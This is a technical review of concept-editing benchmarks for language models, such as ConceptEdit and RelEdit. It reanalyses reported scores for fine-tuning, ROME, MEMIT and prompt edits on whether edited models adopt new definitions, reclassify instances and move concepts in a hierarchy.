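GPT-4 assigns one of the three scores after reading the generated text, the new definition (labeled "sentence A") and the original definition ("sentence B"). Wang and colleagues ran this test only on Llama 2 7B Chat, because the other models more often repeated themselves or wrote incoherently. The table shows how many of the 452 generated definitions were close to the new definition, to neither, and to the original, in that order.

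| Llama 2 7B Chat | Within-superclass | Across-superclass |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 8 / 29 / 415 | 1 / 27 / 424 |
| Fine-tuning | 366 / 15 / 71 | 341 / 11 / 100 |
| ROME | 202 / 66 / 184 | 169 / 81 / 202 |
| MEMIT | 264 / 66 / 122 | 257 / 69 / 126 |
| Prompt edit | 302 / 11 / 139 | 269 / 13 / 170 |

Fine-tuning had perfect reliability but produced the new meaning in only 81% of within-superclass edits and 75% of across-superclass edits. ROME did so in 45% and 37%, and after its across-superclass edits, more definitions kept the old meaning than took on the new one. The distance between the two concepts hardly affected reliability, but it made a visible difference to the definitions for every method except MEMIT. The concept's position in the tree mattered less, though some methods did slightly better on concepts with nothing below them than on those in the middle.

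Reliability is also a poor guide to how the methods rank on Concept Consistency. ROME is second on Reliability and last on Concept Consistency, while the prompt edit is the reverse. Generalization ranks the methods in the same order as Concept Consistency in both versions of the benchmark. Four methods on one model are limited evidence, but a definition that stays changed when the question is reworded may also be more likely to stay changed when the model writes in its own words.

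To check GPT-4's ratings, Wang and colleagues had a graduate student score 50 of the outputs, ten from the unedited model and ten from each editing method. The student's ratings differed from GPT-4's on three, apparently over whether a text was close to the old definition or to neither. They matched on all 25 outputs that GPT-4 had rated close to the new definition. This is encouraging, but with one human grader and 50 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The instructions always listed the new definition first, which might have favoured it. Any such bias must be small, though, because GPT-4 rated only nine of the 904 definitions from before editing as close to the new one.

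It is harder to decide what counts as "close in meaning". In one case the concept's original definition described a law firm, and the new one was "organization responsible for production and transmission of radio and television programs". The model's definition described "the process of creating a detailed plan" for producing a programme. The topic is right, but the definition describes a process rather than an organization, so no broadcaster would fit it. Wang and colleagues count this as partly consistent with the target. A judge who can only choose between the new meaning, the old one and neither has no good way to record a partial match.

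In another case, an edit gave "beach volleyball player" the definition "prospective recipient of an award or position", and the model described someone "who has the potential to participate in the sport of beach volleyball". Wang and colleagues list this as a failure that kept the original meaning. That seems mostly right, but "has the potential" looks like a trace of "prospective", as if the edit had altered the old definition without replacing it. In the oddest failure, an edit gave a prison camp the definition of an asteroid, and the model described a film from 1945 and named its director and cast.

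### Why fine-tuning scores 100% in one study and 47% in another

Niu and colleagues' benchmark, RelEdit, also has 452 definition edits. For fine-tuning, they report a within-superclass reliability of 47.0% on Llama 2 7B and 36.1% on Mistral, while Wang and colleagues report 100% on both. Different edits can't explain the gap, because the two papers give the same reliability and generalization to two decimal places for ROME on GPT-J and on Mistral.

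The difference is in the fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used FT-M. Niu and colleagues used FT-L, with a tight limit on how far the weights could move, and FT-L has to make every token of the target probable at the same position, just after the prompt. For a target of $L$ different tokens, it maximizes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p(y_j \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid x) \le 1,$$

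and the best possible solution gives each token a probability of $1/L$. With a one-word answer such as "Sheffield", this is the right objective. With a thirteen-token definition, success would mean a model that, after "The definition of publisher is", considers all thirteen tokens equally likely to come next, at about 8% each. The training does nothing to teach it their order.

Much of the 47% may therefore come from words that any model would guess. Fine-tuned Mistral had a locality of 97.6% and a reliability of 36.1%, close to the 37.5% of the failed "cyclist" edit, which suggests that fine-tuning had hardly changed the model. The weight limit may also have contributed, and neither study separates the two effects. RelEdit's fine-tuning results come from a method that doesn't suit long targets, so they are weak evidence about what fine-tuning in general does to a concept.

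### Many edits in sequence

Both studies restore the original model after every edit, but anyone maintaining a model in practice would want the edits to accumulate. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used ROME to apply edits from ConceptEdit to Llama 2 7B one after another, then tested the final model on all of them.

They trace the damage from repeated editing to the singular values of the edited matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. The ratio of the largest to the smallest is the condition number, and Ma and colleagues prove that it enters an upper bound on how much a further change can disturb what the matrix already stores. In factual edits to Llama 2, the largest singular value of ROME's accumulated changes rose from 7.3 after 10 edits to 57.6 after 200. Their method, PRUNE, shrinks any singular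 value $\hat\sigma$ of the accumulated changes that exceeds the largest one in the original matrix, $\sigma_{\max}$, to

$$\bar\sigma = \sigma_{\max} + \log_\alpha \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sigma_{\max}},$$

where $\alpha$ controls how strong the restraint is. The table gives efficacy, which is their name for reliability, alongside Instance Change. Here Instance Change is the percentage of old instances that the model stops accepting, minus the percentage that it newly accepts.

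| Edits | ROME: efficacy | ROME: Instance Change | With PRUNE: efficacy | With PRUNE: Instance Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.2 | 25 | 75.7 | 25 |
| 50 | 55.4 | 12 | 56.5 | 8 |
| 100 | 28.3 | 10 | 46.2 | 20 |
| 200 | 10.1 | −9 | 35.8 | 32 |

Plain ROME gets 92.5% of the definition tokens right after a single edit, but only about half after 20 edits. By then the model is also failing at other tasks. It scores 24.7% on a true-or-false test of whether one sentence follows from another, which is well below chance, probably because it often gives neither answer. After 100 edits it scores zero on this test.

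Ma and colleagues found that definition edits deteriorated faster than factual ones. At 100 edits, ROME's performance on facts was still fairly high. They attribute the difference to the abstractness of concepts, but the length of definitions could be just as important. ROME has to fit an entire definition into one vector, so a slight distortion of that vector can corrupt more tokens than it would in a factual edit.

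They also conclude from the low Instance Change that ROME alters definitions without altering which things the model classifies as instances. The results for plain ROME are consistent with this up to 100 edits. The −9 after 200 edits is weak evidence because the model could no longer answer ordinary questions by then. The PRUNE results are harder to interpret. Between 50 and 200 edits, Instance Change rises from 8 to 32 while efficacy falls from 56.5% to 35.8%. The model rejects more old instances as it retains fewer of the new definitions, so the new definitions can hardly be the cause. A damaged model might answer "no" more often, which could be tested by asking it about instances of unedited concepts.

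A January 2026 paper, *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, reports much better retention. Its method, MOSE, multiplies the weight matrix $W$ by an orthogonal matrix $R$ ($R^\top R = I$), which preserves lengths and angles. The new matrix $RW$ has the same singular values as $W$, so the condition number stays constant after any number of edits. After 4,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, ROME and MEMIT score zero on every measure. MOSE has a reliability of 97.0% on within-superclass edits and 78.6% on across-superclass edits, compared with 98.9% on CounterFact. The two kinds of definition edit therefore differ by more than 18 points, whereas they barely differ in reliability after single edits.

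These figures need some caution. A run of 4,000 edits must use each of ConceptEdit's 452 concepts about nine times on average, and the paper doesn't explain how. If the edits repeat the same definitions, the model has several chances to learn each one. The test may also be easier than Ma and colleagues' version, since PRUNE scores 63.0% here after 4,000 across-superclass edits but only 35.8% after 200 edits in its own paper, though that was on an older model. The MOSE results also omit Concept Consistency and Instance Change, so a score of 97.0% doesn't show how many of the new definitions the model would give.

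## Whether instances follow a changed definition

An edited model can write a concept's new definition but still classify instances by the old one. The clearest case is Llama 2 7B Chat (2023) after fine-tuning. In Wang and colleagues' within-superclass edits, it reached 100% reliability and wrote something close to the new definition for 366 of the 452 concepts. Its Instance Change, which measures how often a model stops accepting old instances, was only 0.66%, or three concepts. Fine-tuning Mistral 7B (2023) also gave 100% reliability, with an Instance Change of zero. ROME and MEMIT had a larger effect on Llama 2, but the model still accepted about two-thirds of the old instances.

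The table gives Instance Change, in percent, for within-superclass and then across-superclass edits.

| Model | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 17.70 / 17.48 | 23.01 / 20.13 | 3.32 / 3.98 |
| GPT-J (2021) | 19.25 / 22.34 | 14.16 / 13.27 | 13.05 / 15.27 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat (2023) | 0.66 / 0.44 | 32.74 / 34.51 | 30.75 / 35.62 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 0.00 / 0.00 | 10.62 / 11.06 | 16.81 / 15.93 |

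The two older models look more responsive to fine-tuning, probably in part because it damaged them. Fine-tuning also disrupted GPT-J's definitions of unrelated concepts, so some of its answers about instances might have changed regardless of the new definition.

The distance between the old and new definitions has little effect on how often edited models reject old instances. A model that followed the new definition should reject more of them after across-superclass edits than after within-superclass edits, because across-superclass definitions leave less room for overlap with the old ones. But each method's scores for the two kinds of edit differ by less than five points, and some differ in the opposite direction. This is consistent with the rejections having little to do with what the new definition says, though the evidence is weak because most old instances fail the within-superclass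 definitions too.

### One question per concept

Instance Change depends on the answer to the question "Whether [instance] belongs to category [concept]?" Wang and colleagues put two worked examples before it. The first is whether FrancoAngeli, an Italian publishing house, belongs to the category "publisher", with the answer "yes". The second is whether And Other Stories, a British publishing house, belongs to the category "people", with the answer "no". The first example uses the old definition of "publisher", so it contradicts the edit to that concept, which is only one of the 452 edits.

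Let $I_\theta(t \in C)$ be 1 if the unedited model answers "yes" for instance $t$ and 0 if it answers "no", and let $I_{\theta_e}(t \in C^*)$ be the same for the edited model. For each edit, the score is

$$I_\theta(t \in C) - I_{\theta_e}(t \in C^*)$$

This is 1 if the model used to accept the instance and now rejects it, 0 if its answer is the same, and −1 if it used to reject the instance and now accepts it. The average is therefore a net figure. Niu and colleagues use the same name for a simpler score,

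$$1 - G_{\theta_e}(C^*, t),$$

where $G$ is also 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". It counts every rejection after the edit, including any that the model would have made before it.

Each concept has about 19 listed instances, but the test seems to use only one of them. The weight-edit scores in both papers match whole numbers divided by 452, after rounding (0.66% is 3/452, and 32.74% is 148/452). Averages over all the instances would not consistently match such fractions. The test files released by zjunlp, the Zhejiang University group behind ConceptEdit, also have room for only one instance question per edit.

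With 452 yes-or-no answers, a score near 33% has a sampling error of about plus or minus four points. ROME leads MEMIT by nine questions on Llama 2 in within-superclass edits, which is too small a difference to be strong evidence that ROME does better. A single question also can't show how far a change extends within a concept, because a model that no longer classifies Victoria University Press as a publisher may still classify Marvel Comics as one.

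### Negative scores on GPT-J

Wang and colleagues report an Instance Change of −18.14% for within-superclass prompt edits on GPT-J. A negative score means that the model newly accepted more old instances than it dropped. The filtering was supposed to ensure that the unedited model accepted every test instance, which should make a negative score impossible.

The exceptions were among the instances that the model itself had to suggest. Wang and colleagues explain that these instances did not always pass the test question before the edit. Oddly, GPT-J answered "yes" for such instances after the prompt edit.

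For ROME, MEMIT and prompt edits on GPT-J, Niu and colleagues' score is exactly 84 questions higher than Wang and colleagues', for both within-superclass and across-superclass edits. The two papers' scoring formulas would produce this constant difference if both groups asked about the same instances and the unedited GPT-J rejected 84 of them, which is probably what happened. In that case, GPT-J accepted 368 of the 452 instances before any edit and 450 after the within-superclass prompt edits.

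After being edited with ROME, GPT-J rejected 148 old instances, which Niu and colleagues report as 32.74%. It had already rejected 84 before the edit, so the net change was 64, or 14.16%. More than half of the apparent effect was therefore there before the edit.

Both papers report 19.25% for fine-tuning on GPT-J, but this match does not show a successful replication, because the two groups used different formulas and different versions of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' result would be about 38% on Niu and colleagues' formula.

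The disagreement over Llama 2 is harder to explain. For within-superclass ROME edits, Niu and colleagues report an Instance Change of 40.71%, while Wang and colleagues earlier reported 32.74%. Earlier rejections may explain some of the difference, but the models also differ, since Wang and colleagues edited the chat version and Niu and colleagues list plain Llama 2 7B.

### What RelEdit adds

A new definition should add new instances as well as exclude old ones. If "island" now means "athlete who plays American football", then American football players should become islands. RelEdit, the benchmark by Niu and colleagues, also tests this.

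It is the same size as ConceptEdit and draws on the same sources, and each concept again gets one within-superclass and one across-superclass replacement definition. The within-superclass replacements come from 243 different concepts and the across-superclass ones from 286, so some definitions are used in several edits.

Niu and colleagues then filtered the instances by giving each model a few worked examples and asking whether each instance belonged to its concept. They report keeping only the instances on which every model agreed with DBpedia. This is hard to reconcile with the 84 old instances that GPT-J seems to have rejected before editing.

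Three volunteers also each checked 300 randomly chosen examples. They agreed that the original definition supported the concept's name in 94% to 96% of cases, but they did not check the instances.

In the "island" edit, each of the three instance measures has its own question:

- Instance Change asks whether Saba Island, in the United States Virgin Islands, belongs to the category "island". The expected answer is "no".
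- Portability asks whether Adam Bisnowaty, an American football player, belongs to the category "island". The expected answer is "yes". The score is $G_{\theta_e}(C^*, t^*)$, where $t^*$ is an instance of the concept that supplied the new definition.
- Instance Locality asks whether Salyut 6 belongs to the category "space station". The edited model scores 1 if it gives the same answer as the unedited model and 0 if it doesn't.

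Two further measures test the concept's place among the superclasses.

### Models that say "yes" to everything

The highest Portability in RelEdit is 98.23%, for GPT-2 XL after a MEND edit. However, the edited model accepts nearly every instance, old or new, so this score doesn't show that it absorbed the new definitions. Its Instance Change is 0.22%, which means that it rejected only one old instance out of 452.

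A model that always answers "yes" may also do well on Instance Locality. Niu and colleagues print two example questions, Salyut 6 as a space station and Field Combat as a video game, and both memberships are true. If the other questions are similar, such a model will never change its answer. GPT-2 XL scores 98.67% on Instance Locality after MEND. The filtering can't detect the problem because it also uses only memberships that DBpedia lists as true, so a model that tends to answer "yes" passes even if it has no information about the instances.

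A simple way to allow for this habit is to compare how often the edited model accepts new instances with how often it accepts old ones. The first rate is Portability, and the second is 100 minus Instance Change. The difference, which neither paper calculates, is

$$D = \text{Portability} - (100 - \text{Instance Change}) = \text{Portability} + \text{Instance Change} - 100$$

A perfect edit scores +100, and a model that still sorts perfectly by the old definition scores −100. A model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" scores zero. Medical statisticians use the same calculation, called Youden's index, to judge diagnostic tests. The table gives this index for within-superclass edits, calculated from Niu and colleagues' scores.

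| Model and method | Instance Change | Portability | Instance Locality | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 0.22 | 98.23 | 98.67 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 23.23 | 75.22 | 87.39 | −1.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 32.74 | 57.52 | 83.19 | −9.7 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 31.64 | 17.92 | 99.56 | −50.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning | 15.93 | 11.06 | 90.49 | −73.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEND | 14.38 | 11.50 | 89.82 | −74.1 |
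| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 40.71 | 19.47 | 92.70 | −39.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 34.07 | 25.66 | 91.15 | −40.3 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuning | 0.00 | 50.66 | 100.00 | −49.3 |
| Mistral 7B, MEND | 0.22 | 56.64 | 99.56 | −43.1 |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 10.62 | 78.32 | 99.56 | −11.1 |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 16.59 | 65.04 | 99.56 | −18.4 |

Every value is negative, so old instances still have the advantage under the new definition. After ROME edits, Llama 2 accepts 59% of old instances and 19% of new ones. Niu and colleagues tested all 32 combinations of four weight edits, four models and two kinds of replacement. $D$ is positive in only two of them, both across-superclass edits to GPT-2 XL, and the larger value is 2.4.

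GPT-2 XL's near-zero values of $D$ do not indicate more successful edits than the other values. ROME and MEND reach the same $D$ on this model with quite different scores, because ROME makes the model reject about a quarter of the instances in both groups, without rejecting the correct ones more often than the others.

On Llama 2, ROME's edit specifically affects questions that mention the edited concept. A general drift towards "no" can't explain its Instance Change, because that should have changed answers to the unrelated questions about as often, and only 7% of them changed. But the edit mostly makes the model stop counting old instances as members of the concept, and it adds far fewer new ones.

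### The missing baseline

$D$ shows which instances a model prefers after an edit, but not how much the edit changed that preference. Measuring the change requires the unedited model's answers to the same questions, which Niu and colleagues don't report.

The fine-tuning barely altered Mistral. It left all the answers to the Instance Locality questions unchanged, yet the fine-tuned model accepted 51% of the new instances. This suggests that the unedited Mistral would probably have accepted about half of them too. If so, only about 28 points of ROME's 78% Portability would be due to the edit.

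Some of those points may be for answers that were already correct under the old definition. One within-superclass edit in the zjunlp data gives "person" the definition of a motorsport racer, but a racing driver was already a person. Another gives "sports league" the definition of a soccer league, which was already a sports league.

The Llama 2 results give a similar hint. Fine-tuning reached a reliability of only 47% on the new definition, while MEND reached 93%, yet their Instance Change and Portability scores are almost the same. The across-superclass edits show the same agreement. The simplest explanation is that neither method much changed how the model sorts instances, which would mean its $D$ was already about −74 before editing.

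If these guesses are right, ROME raised $D$ by about 34 points on Llama 2 and 38 on Mistral. The two models would then be about equally responsive, although Llama 2 looks almost four times as responsive on Instance Change alone. Llama 2 mostly stopped accepting old instances, while Mistral mostly started accepting new ones. Mistral also rejected more old instances than before, so it had not simply become more likely to answer "yes".

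Under a stricter test, which needs no baseline, an edit carries over to instances only if the model both rejects the old instance and accepts the new one. Each edit has one question of each kind, so the share of edits that pass can't exceed the lower of the two scores. For ROME on Llama 2, at most 88 of the 452 within-superclass edits (19%) could pass. The highest limit for any weight edit in the main experiment is 33%, for ROME on GPT-J, but GPT-J seems to have been rejecting many of those old instances before the edit. The true figures could be much lower, because the published averages don't show whether the two correct answers ever came from the same edit.

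### Errors in the instance lists

The civil war listed under "military person" is one of many such mistakes. The zjunlp data lists "Tesla coil" as a baseball league, "Economy of Austria" as a music festival, "Eddy current" as an artery and two ciphers as nobility. Most of the faulty lists have only one or two wrong entries out of twenty, but some have more. The list of music genres, for example, includes "Weather", "Software Development" and "Women's health".

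These lists appear to predate the filtering, so many of the mistakes may never have been used in a test. A model that classifies Tesla coils correctly would have answered "no", which would have removed that item from the list. But the filter works worst for models that answer "yes" too readily. Niu and colleagues also repeat one of the mistakes in one of their prompts, which gives the 27th Indiana Infantry Regiment as a sample instance of "military person".

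The two versions of Instance Change score a mistaken instance differently. The correct answer about the civil war is "No" both before and after the edit. Wang and colleagues' formula gives no credit for an unchanged answer, whereas Niu and colleagues' formula counts it as a success.

Sometimes the original definition is wrong instead. "Christian Bishop" lists clergymen as its instances, but its definition reads "college basketball player (2019–2020) Creighton", presumably because the Wikidata search found a player with that name. The definition of "American Leader" describes a US president, but its instances include the Apache leaders Victorio and Mangas Coloradas. These instances don't fit the definitions even before any edit. These few mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points, but they could easily account for a score of 0.22% or 0.66%, which depends on one or three answers.

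### Instance scores and the quality of the definition

Niu and colleagues argue that a model with high instance scores tends to capture the meaning of the new definition better. As evidence, they measured Concept Consistency for Llama 2 after ROME, MEMIT and prompt edits, and found that ROME and MEMIT did well at changing the meaning of what the model wrote. They did not include fine-tuning, the strongest test of the claim.

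Wang and colleagues report Instance Change for Llama 2 7B Chat. The table also repeats the number of within-superclass edits after which the model wrote something close to the new definition.

| Method | New definitions, out of 452 | Instance Change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 366 | 0.66 |
| Prompt edit | 302 | 3.76 |
| MEMIT | 264 | 30.75 |
| ROME | 202 | 32.74 |

The better a method is at making Llama 2 write the new definition, the fewer old instances the model drops. For across-superclass edits, the methods rank in the same order, except that MEMIT has a slightly higher Instance Change than ROME.

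The claim does not fully hold even for the three methods that Niu and colleagues chose. They say ROME and MEMIT do better than prompt edits on the instance measures for Llama 2. This is true of Instance Change, but the prompt edit scores 38.5% on Portability, well above ROME's 19.5% and MEMIT's 25.7%.

They also suggest that larger models tend to do better on the instance measures, but their own ROME results for Qwen2 (2024) don't support this. As the model grows from 0.5 to 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, within-superclass Instance Change falls from 30.3% to 21.5% to 18.8%. Portability rises from 55.1% to 62.0%, then drops to 49.6%. Reliability is about 99% or higher at all three sizes, so the largest model has learned the new definition's wording at least as well as the others.

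These results don't show that learning a definition properly prevents a model from applying it. They cover only four methods on one model, and the methods differ in many other ways, including which layers they change and how. Within any one method, the edits that produce the best definitions could still be the ones that change the model's answers about instances. Testing this would require comparing the definition a model writes after each edit with its answers about that concept's instances, but both papers report only averages. For fine-tuning on Llama 2, there would be little to compare, because hundreds of the new definitions came with no change in the tested instance.

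## Whether the concept moves in the hierarchy

Under its old definition, "island" belongs to the superclass "place". If an edit gives it the definition "athlete who plays American football", it should move to the superclass that contains athletes, which in DBpedia is "species". Questions about instances never mention the superclass, so a model could classify every football player as an island and still classify islands as places. Niu and colleagues therefore also ask two questions about the concept itself.

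### Alignment Belong and Alignment Compare

Alignment Belong is the share of edits after which the model says the redefined concept belongs to the new definition's superclass. For the island edit, the question is "Whether island belongs to superclass species?" Alignment Compare tests whether the model places the redefined concept in the same superclass as the target concept, which supplied the new definition. For the same edit, the question is "Do island and american football player belong to the same superclass?" In both tests, "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 0.

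Neither score measures whether the model still places the concept in its old superclass. A model that classed islands as both places and species would pass, and so would one that answered "yes" to everything. GPT-2 XL, which accepted nearly every instance after a MEND edit, also has the highest Alignment Belong score of any weight edit across superclasses, at 95.6%.

The superclasses also cause problems. Few English speakers would call "American football player" a kind of species, so a model that had fully learned the new definition might reasonably answer "no" when asked whether it is one. One superclass contains 163 of the 452 concepts, so more than a third of the within-superclass questions should name it, and a model's response to that one word could change the score substantially.

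The table gives Alignment Belong separately for edits within and across superclasses, and Alignment Compare, which RelEdit uses only for edits across superclasses. All values are percentages.

| Method | GPT-2 XL (2019) | GPT-J (2021) | Llama 2 7B (2023) | Mistral 7B (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 72.1 / 67.3 / 46.5 | 69.0 / 72.1 / 67.5 | 49.8 / 30.5 / 8.8 | 91.4 / 64.2 / 9.5 |
| MEND | 93.8 / 95.6 / 67.7 | 38.7 / 33.8 / 18.6 | 52.2 / 31.6 / 9.7 | 93.1 / 68.4 / 13.7 |
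| ROME | 76.8 / 81.6 / 55.3 | 48.7 / 47.8 / 42.0 | 65.3 / 49.3 / 32.3 | 95.6 / 89.8 / 65.3 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 / 93.1 / 57.1 | 38.9 / 32.5 / 18.4 | 64.8 / 51.8 / 29.6 | 87.2 / 74.8 / 36.3 |
| Prompt edit | 76.5 / 74.3 / 87.4 | 85.4 / 79.0 / 91.6 | 84.5 / 79.4 / 93.4 | 88.5 / 77.7 / 95.1 |

On Llama 2, prompt edits do much better than ROME on both tests, but on Mistral, ROME has the higher Alignment Belong score. Prompt edits lead on Alignment Compare for every model. Part of that lead may come from word overlap between the edit and the question, since the prompt puts the line "Definition of island: athlete who plays American football" above a question about islands and American football players.

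The two tests often disagree about the same edit. After across-superclass ROME edits, Llama 2's answers placed 223 concepts in the new superclass, but indicated that the concept and its target share a superclass for only 146. In at least 77 cases, its answers therefore placed the concept in the new superclass but indicated that the target did not share it. After prompt edits, the mismatch was reversed. In at least 63 cases, the answers indicated that the two concepts share a superclass, but not the one that DBpedia gives.

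### Edits that require no move

A within-superclass edit does not change the correct superclass, so "military person" should stay under "species" when it takes on the definition of "jockey". The right answer to the Alignment Belong question is "yes" both before and after the edit, so a model would pass even if the edit had no effect. When an edit moves a concept to a different superclass, the right answer changes from "no" to "yes".

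In Niu and colleagues' results, Mistral averages 91.1% within superclasses and 77.7% across them over MEND, ROME, MEMIT and prompt edits. A gap in this direction would appear even if the updates didn't spread. Niu and colleagues, however, treat the two settings as measuring the same thing and conclude that an update spreads more easily between concepts that already share a superclass.

RelEdit doesn't report the unedited model's answers, which a fair comparison needs. Fine-tuned Mistral is a usable substitute because RelEdit's version of fine-tuning hardly changed the model. It scores 91.4% within superclasses and 64.2% across them. Compared with this baseline, the four methods gained nothing on average within superclasses, where the concept should keep its position, and about 13 points across them, where it should move. All the evidence that editing moves the concept therefore comes from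 the cross-superclass setting, which Niu and colleagues describe as harder. ROME gains 26 points there, and 56 on Alignment Compare.

The same substitute is less reliable for Llama 2, which fine-tuning disturbed more, although MEND gives nearly identical scores. Measured against that substitute, ROME gained 19 points on edits across superclasses, but it also gained 15 on edits within a superclass. The 15 points can't reflect a move, since those edits gave the concept no new superclass. ROME may have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about the edited concept, which would also explain some of the 19 points.

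### Larger models

Niu and colleagues state in their main text that larger models do better on these related questions. They report the opposite for Alignment Belong in their appendix, and the figures support the appendix.

| Edit and model | Belong, within | Belong, across | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit, Llama 2 7B | 84.5 | 79.4 | 93.4 |
| Prompt edit, Llama 2 13B | 58.6 | 49.6 | 80.1 |
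| Prompt edit, Baichuan2 7B (2023) | 96.9 | 90.7 | 98.2 |
| Prompt edit, Baichuan2 13B (2023) | 37.6 | 28.1 | 73.0 |
| Prompt edit, Qwen2 0.5B (2024) | 95.1 | 94.0 | 46.7 |
| Prompt edit, Qwen2 1.5B (2024) | 90.7 | 81.4 | 92.0 |
| Prompt edit, Qwen2 7B (2024) | 56.2 | 40.5 | 79.9 |
| ROME, Qwen2 0.5B | 22.8 | 20.8 | 6.9 |
| ROME, Qwen2 1.5B | 73.9 | 70.1 | 31.0 |
| ROME, Qwen2 7B | 60.0 | 53.8 | 60.8 |

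With prompt edits, Alignment Belong falls with every increase in model size. The within-superclass scores, where the model has nothing to update, fall almost as far as the across-superclass scores. The drops are 26 and 30 points respectively for Llama 2, and 59 and 63 for Baichuan2. This counts against the explanation Niu and colleagues suggest, that larger models store more kinds of relations between concepts and so are harder to update thoroughly, because that should mainly lower the across-superclass scores. Larger models seem to answer superclass questions differently from smaller ones whether or not the edit changes the superclass.

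Part of the reason for Baichuan2's fall is that the larger model answers "no" more often in general. After within-superclass prompt edits, the 13-billion-parameter version rejected 34% of old instances, compared with 5% for the smaller version, and it also accepted far fewer new ones. Llama 2's answers about instances hardly changed with size, so its fall must have another cause. The larger Llama 2 may be less likely to call a football player a species, and asking both versions before any edit would test this.

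With ROME on Qwen2, Alignment Belong rises and then falls as model size increases, while Alignment Compare rises at each step. Three sizes of one model are too few to show which pattern is typical.

### Shifting a concept's position directly

Poor scores on these tests need not mean that models lack a usable record of where things belong. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, changed a thing's place in a hierarchy by altering the hidden state while the model read its name. They first fitted a separate linear map for each level of a hierarchy, such as city to country or country to region. From each map they derived a direction $v_c$ for every parent $c$. To move something from parent $c$ to parent $c'$, they changed the hidden state $h$ at the last token of its name, in every layer:

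$$h \leftarrow h + \beta \lVert h \rVert (v_{c'} - v_c)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the push. The attempt succeeds if the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one. In Llama 3.1 8B (2024), it succeeded for 67% of places, 65% of people and 35% of research topics. For example, the model reclassified Hank Aaron from baseball player to soccer player, but still classified LeBron James as a basketball player when the intended category was tennis player.

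The intervention lasts only while the model processes that input, and the test covers only the immediate parent. Sakata and colleagues also used the directions to read a thing's position at each level without intervening, and the results were sometimes inconsistent across levels. Their method placed the Chinese town of Leping in India at one level and, correctly, in Eastern Asia at the next. If a model encodes the levels separately, moving a concept to a new parent may leave its more distant superclasses unchanged.

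### Whether a concept's level matters

An edit to a broad concept such as "person" should have more consequences than an edit to "jockey", which has little or nothing below it in the hierarchy. Wang and colleagues found that a concept's position had little effect on how often Llama 2 7B Chat wrote the new definition, but they measured nothing else, so their result doesn't show what happens to the concepts below the edited one.

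Luo and colleagues report that level in the hierarchy matters a good deal. In *KnowledgeSmith*, they had GPT-4o generate a graph of connected topics for biology, economics, history and physics, and label each topic as root, intermediate or leaf. They chose one fact per subject and made it false, for example by changing the date of the discovery of the DNA double helix from 1953 to 1955. They used further prompts to write four-option questions about the fact at each level. They edited 13 models of 1 to 123 billion parameters, separately at each level and with between 1 and 10,000 training examples. Their main editing method was AlphaEdit, a relative of MEMIT that restricts the weight change to protect other stored knowledge.

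These levels sort questions about a concept, not classes and subclasses. A root question is about what the double helix is, an intermediate one is about its role in genetics, and a leaf question is about how it affected forensic science. The sorting is also inconsistent. One list includes the date of discovery among the root questions, but the instructions to GPT-4o use it as the sample leaf-level fact.

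Luo and colleagues conclude that root edits have a lower ceiling than leaf edits, which they say can reach near-perfect accuracy with few examples. They argue this is because a change to a broad topic has to stay coherent with everything that depends on it. A supplementary experiment with MEND partly supports the ranking. Leaf edits were the most accurate, but they were not near-perfect, and intermediate edits were the least accurate. Averaged over the four subjects, accuracy after 100 examples was 36% for leaf edits, 31% for root edits and 29% for intermediate edits. After 10,000 examples, leaf accuracy was still 35%, but the other two had fallen below 20%.

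The full AlphaEdit results don't show the ranking. Averaged over the 13 models and four subjects, accuracy after 100 examples was about 29% for root edits, 29% for intermediate edits and 25% for leaf edits, when guessing would give 25%. The individual scores are very unstable. The highest was 83%, for a leaf edit in economics on the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small after one training example, and it fell to 4% after ten. All the scores are multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 questions per test.

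Some of the better scores probably come from broken models. In Gemma 2B and the two Mistral models, accuracy on a general knowledge test often fell to 22.95%. Whenever this happened, the score for the edit was exactly 54.17% in economics and exactly 58.33% in physics, for all three models and at every level. The simplest explanation is that these models had begun to choose the same option letter every time. Larger models were not reliably more robust. The 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large fell from 82% to about 25% on general knowledge after ten examples, while the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 mostly stayed near 54%.

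### Changed answers and right answers

Luo and colleagues also report that edits "over-spread", changing related answers by accident. In open-ended tests, they recorded this failure at a rate of 35% for editing and 15% for deliberate forgetting. In one of their examples, an edit to the date of general relativity also changes the date of special relativity. The edit did spread to a neighbouring fact, but that fact should have stayed the same.

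Their main measure of over-spreading is less clear. They define it as the average distance between the model's predictions before and after the edit, over a set of related questions $Q$:

$$\frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{x \in Q} d\big(p_{\theta_e}(\cdot \mid x),\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

This measure counts any change, right or wrong. For its reported results, though, the paper uses one minus the accuracy on multi-hop questions, which approach the edited fact indirectly. Under the paper's own design, the answers to these questions should change, so a model that kept all its old answers would get a high over-spreading score even though the edit had not spread. This may be why the paper says in the introduction that the problem is worst at higher levels, but in the results that it is worst at lower ones.

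The two groups' findings are compatible because an edit's reach is separate from its accuracy. Level can make little difference to whether a model states a new definition, as Wang and colleagues found, even when the same edit disturbs related answers in ways unrelated to what the definition implies. RelEdit's Mistral results include both changes that the new definitions imply and changes that they don't. Compared with the barely altered fine-tuned model, MEMIT put a net 48 more concepts into the correct new superclass when they should have moved, but a net 19 concepts dropped out of the correct superclass when they should have stayed.

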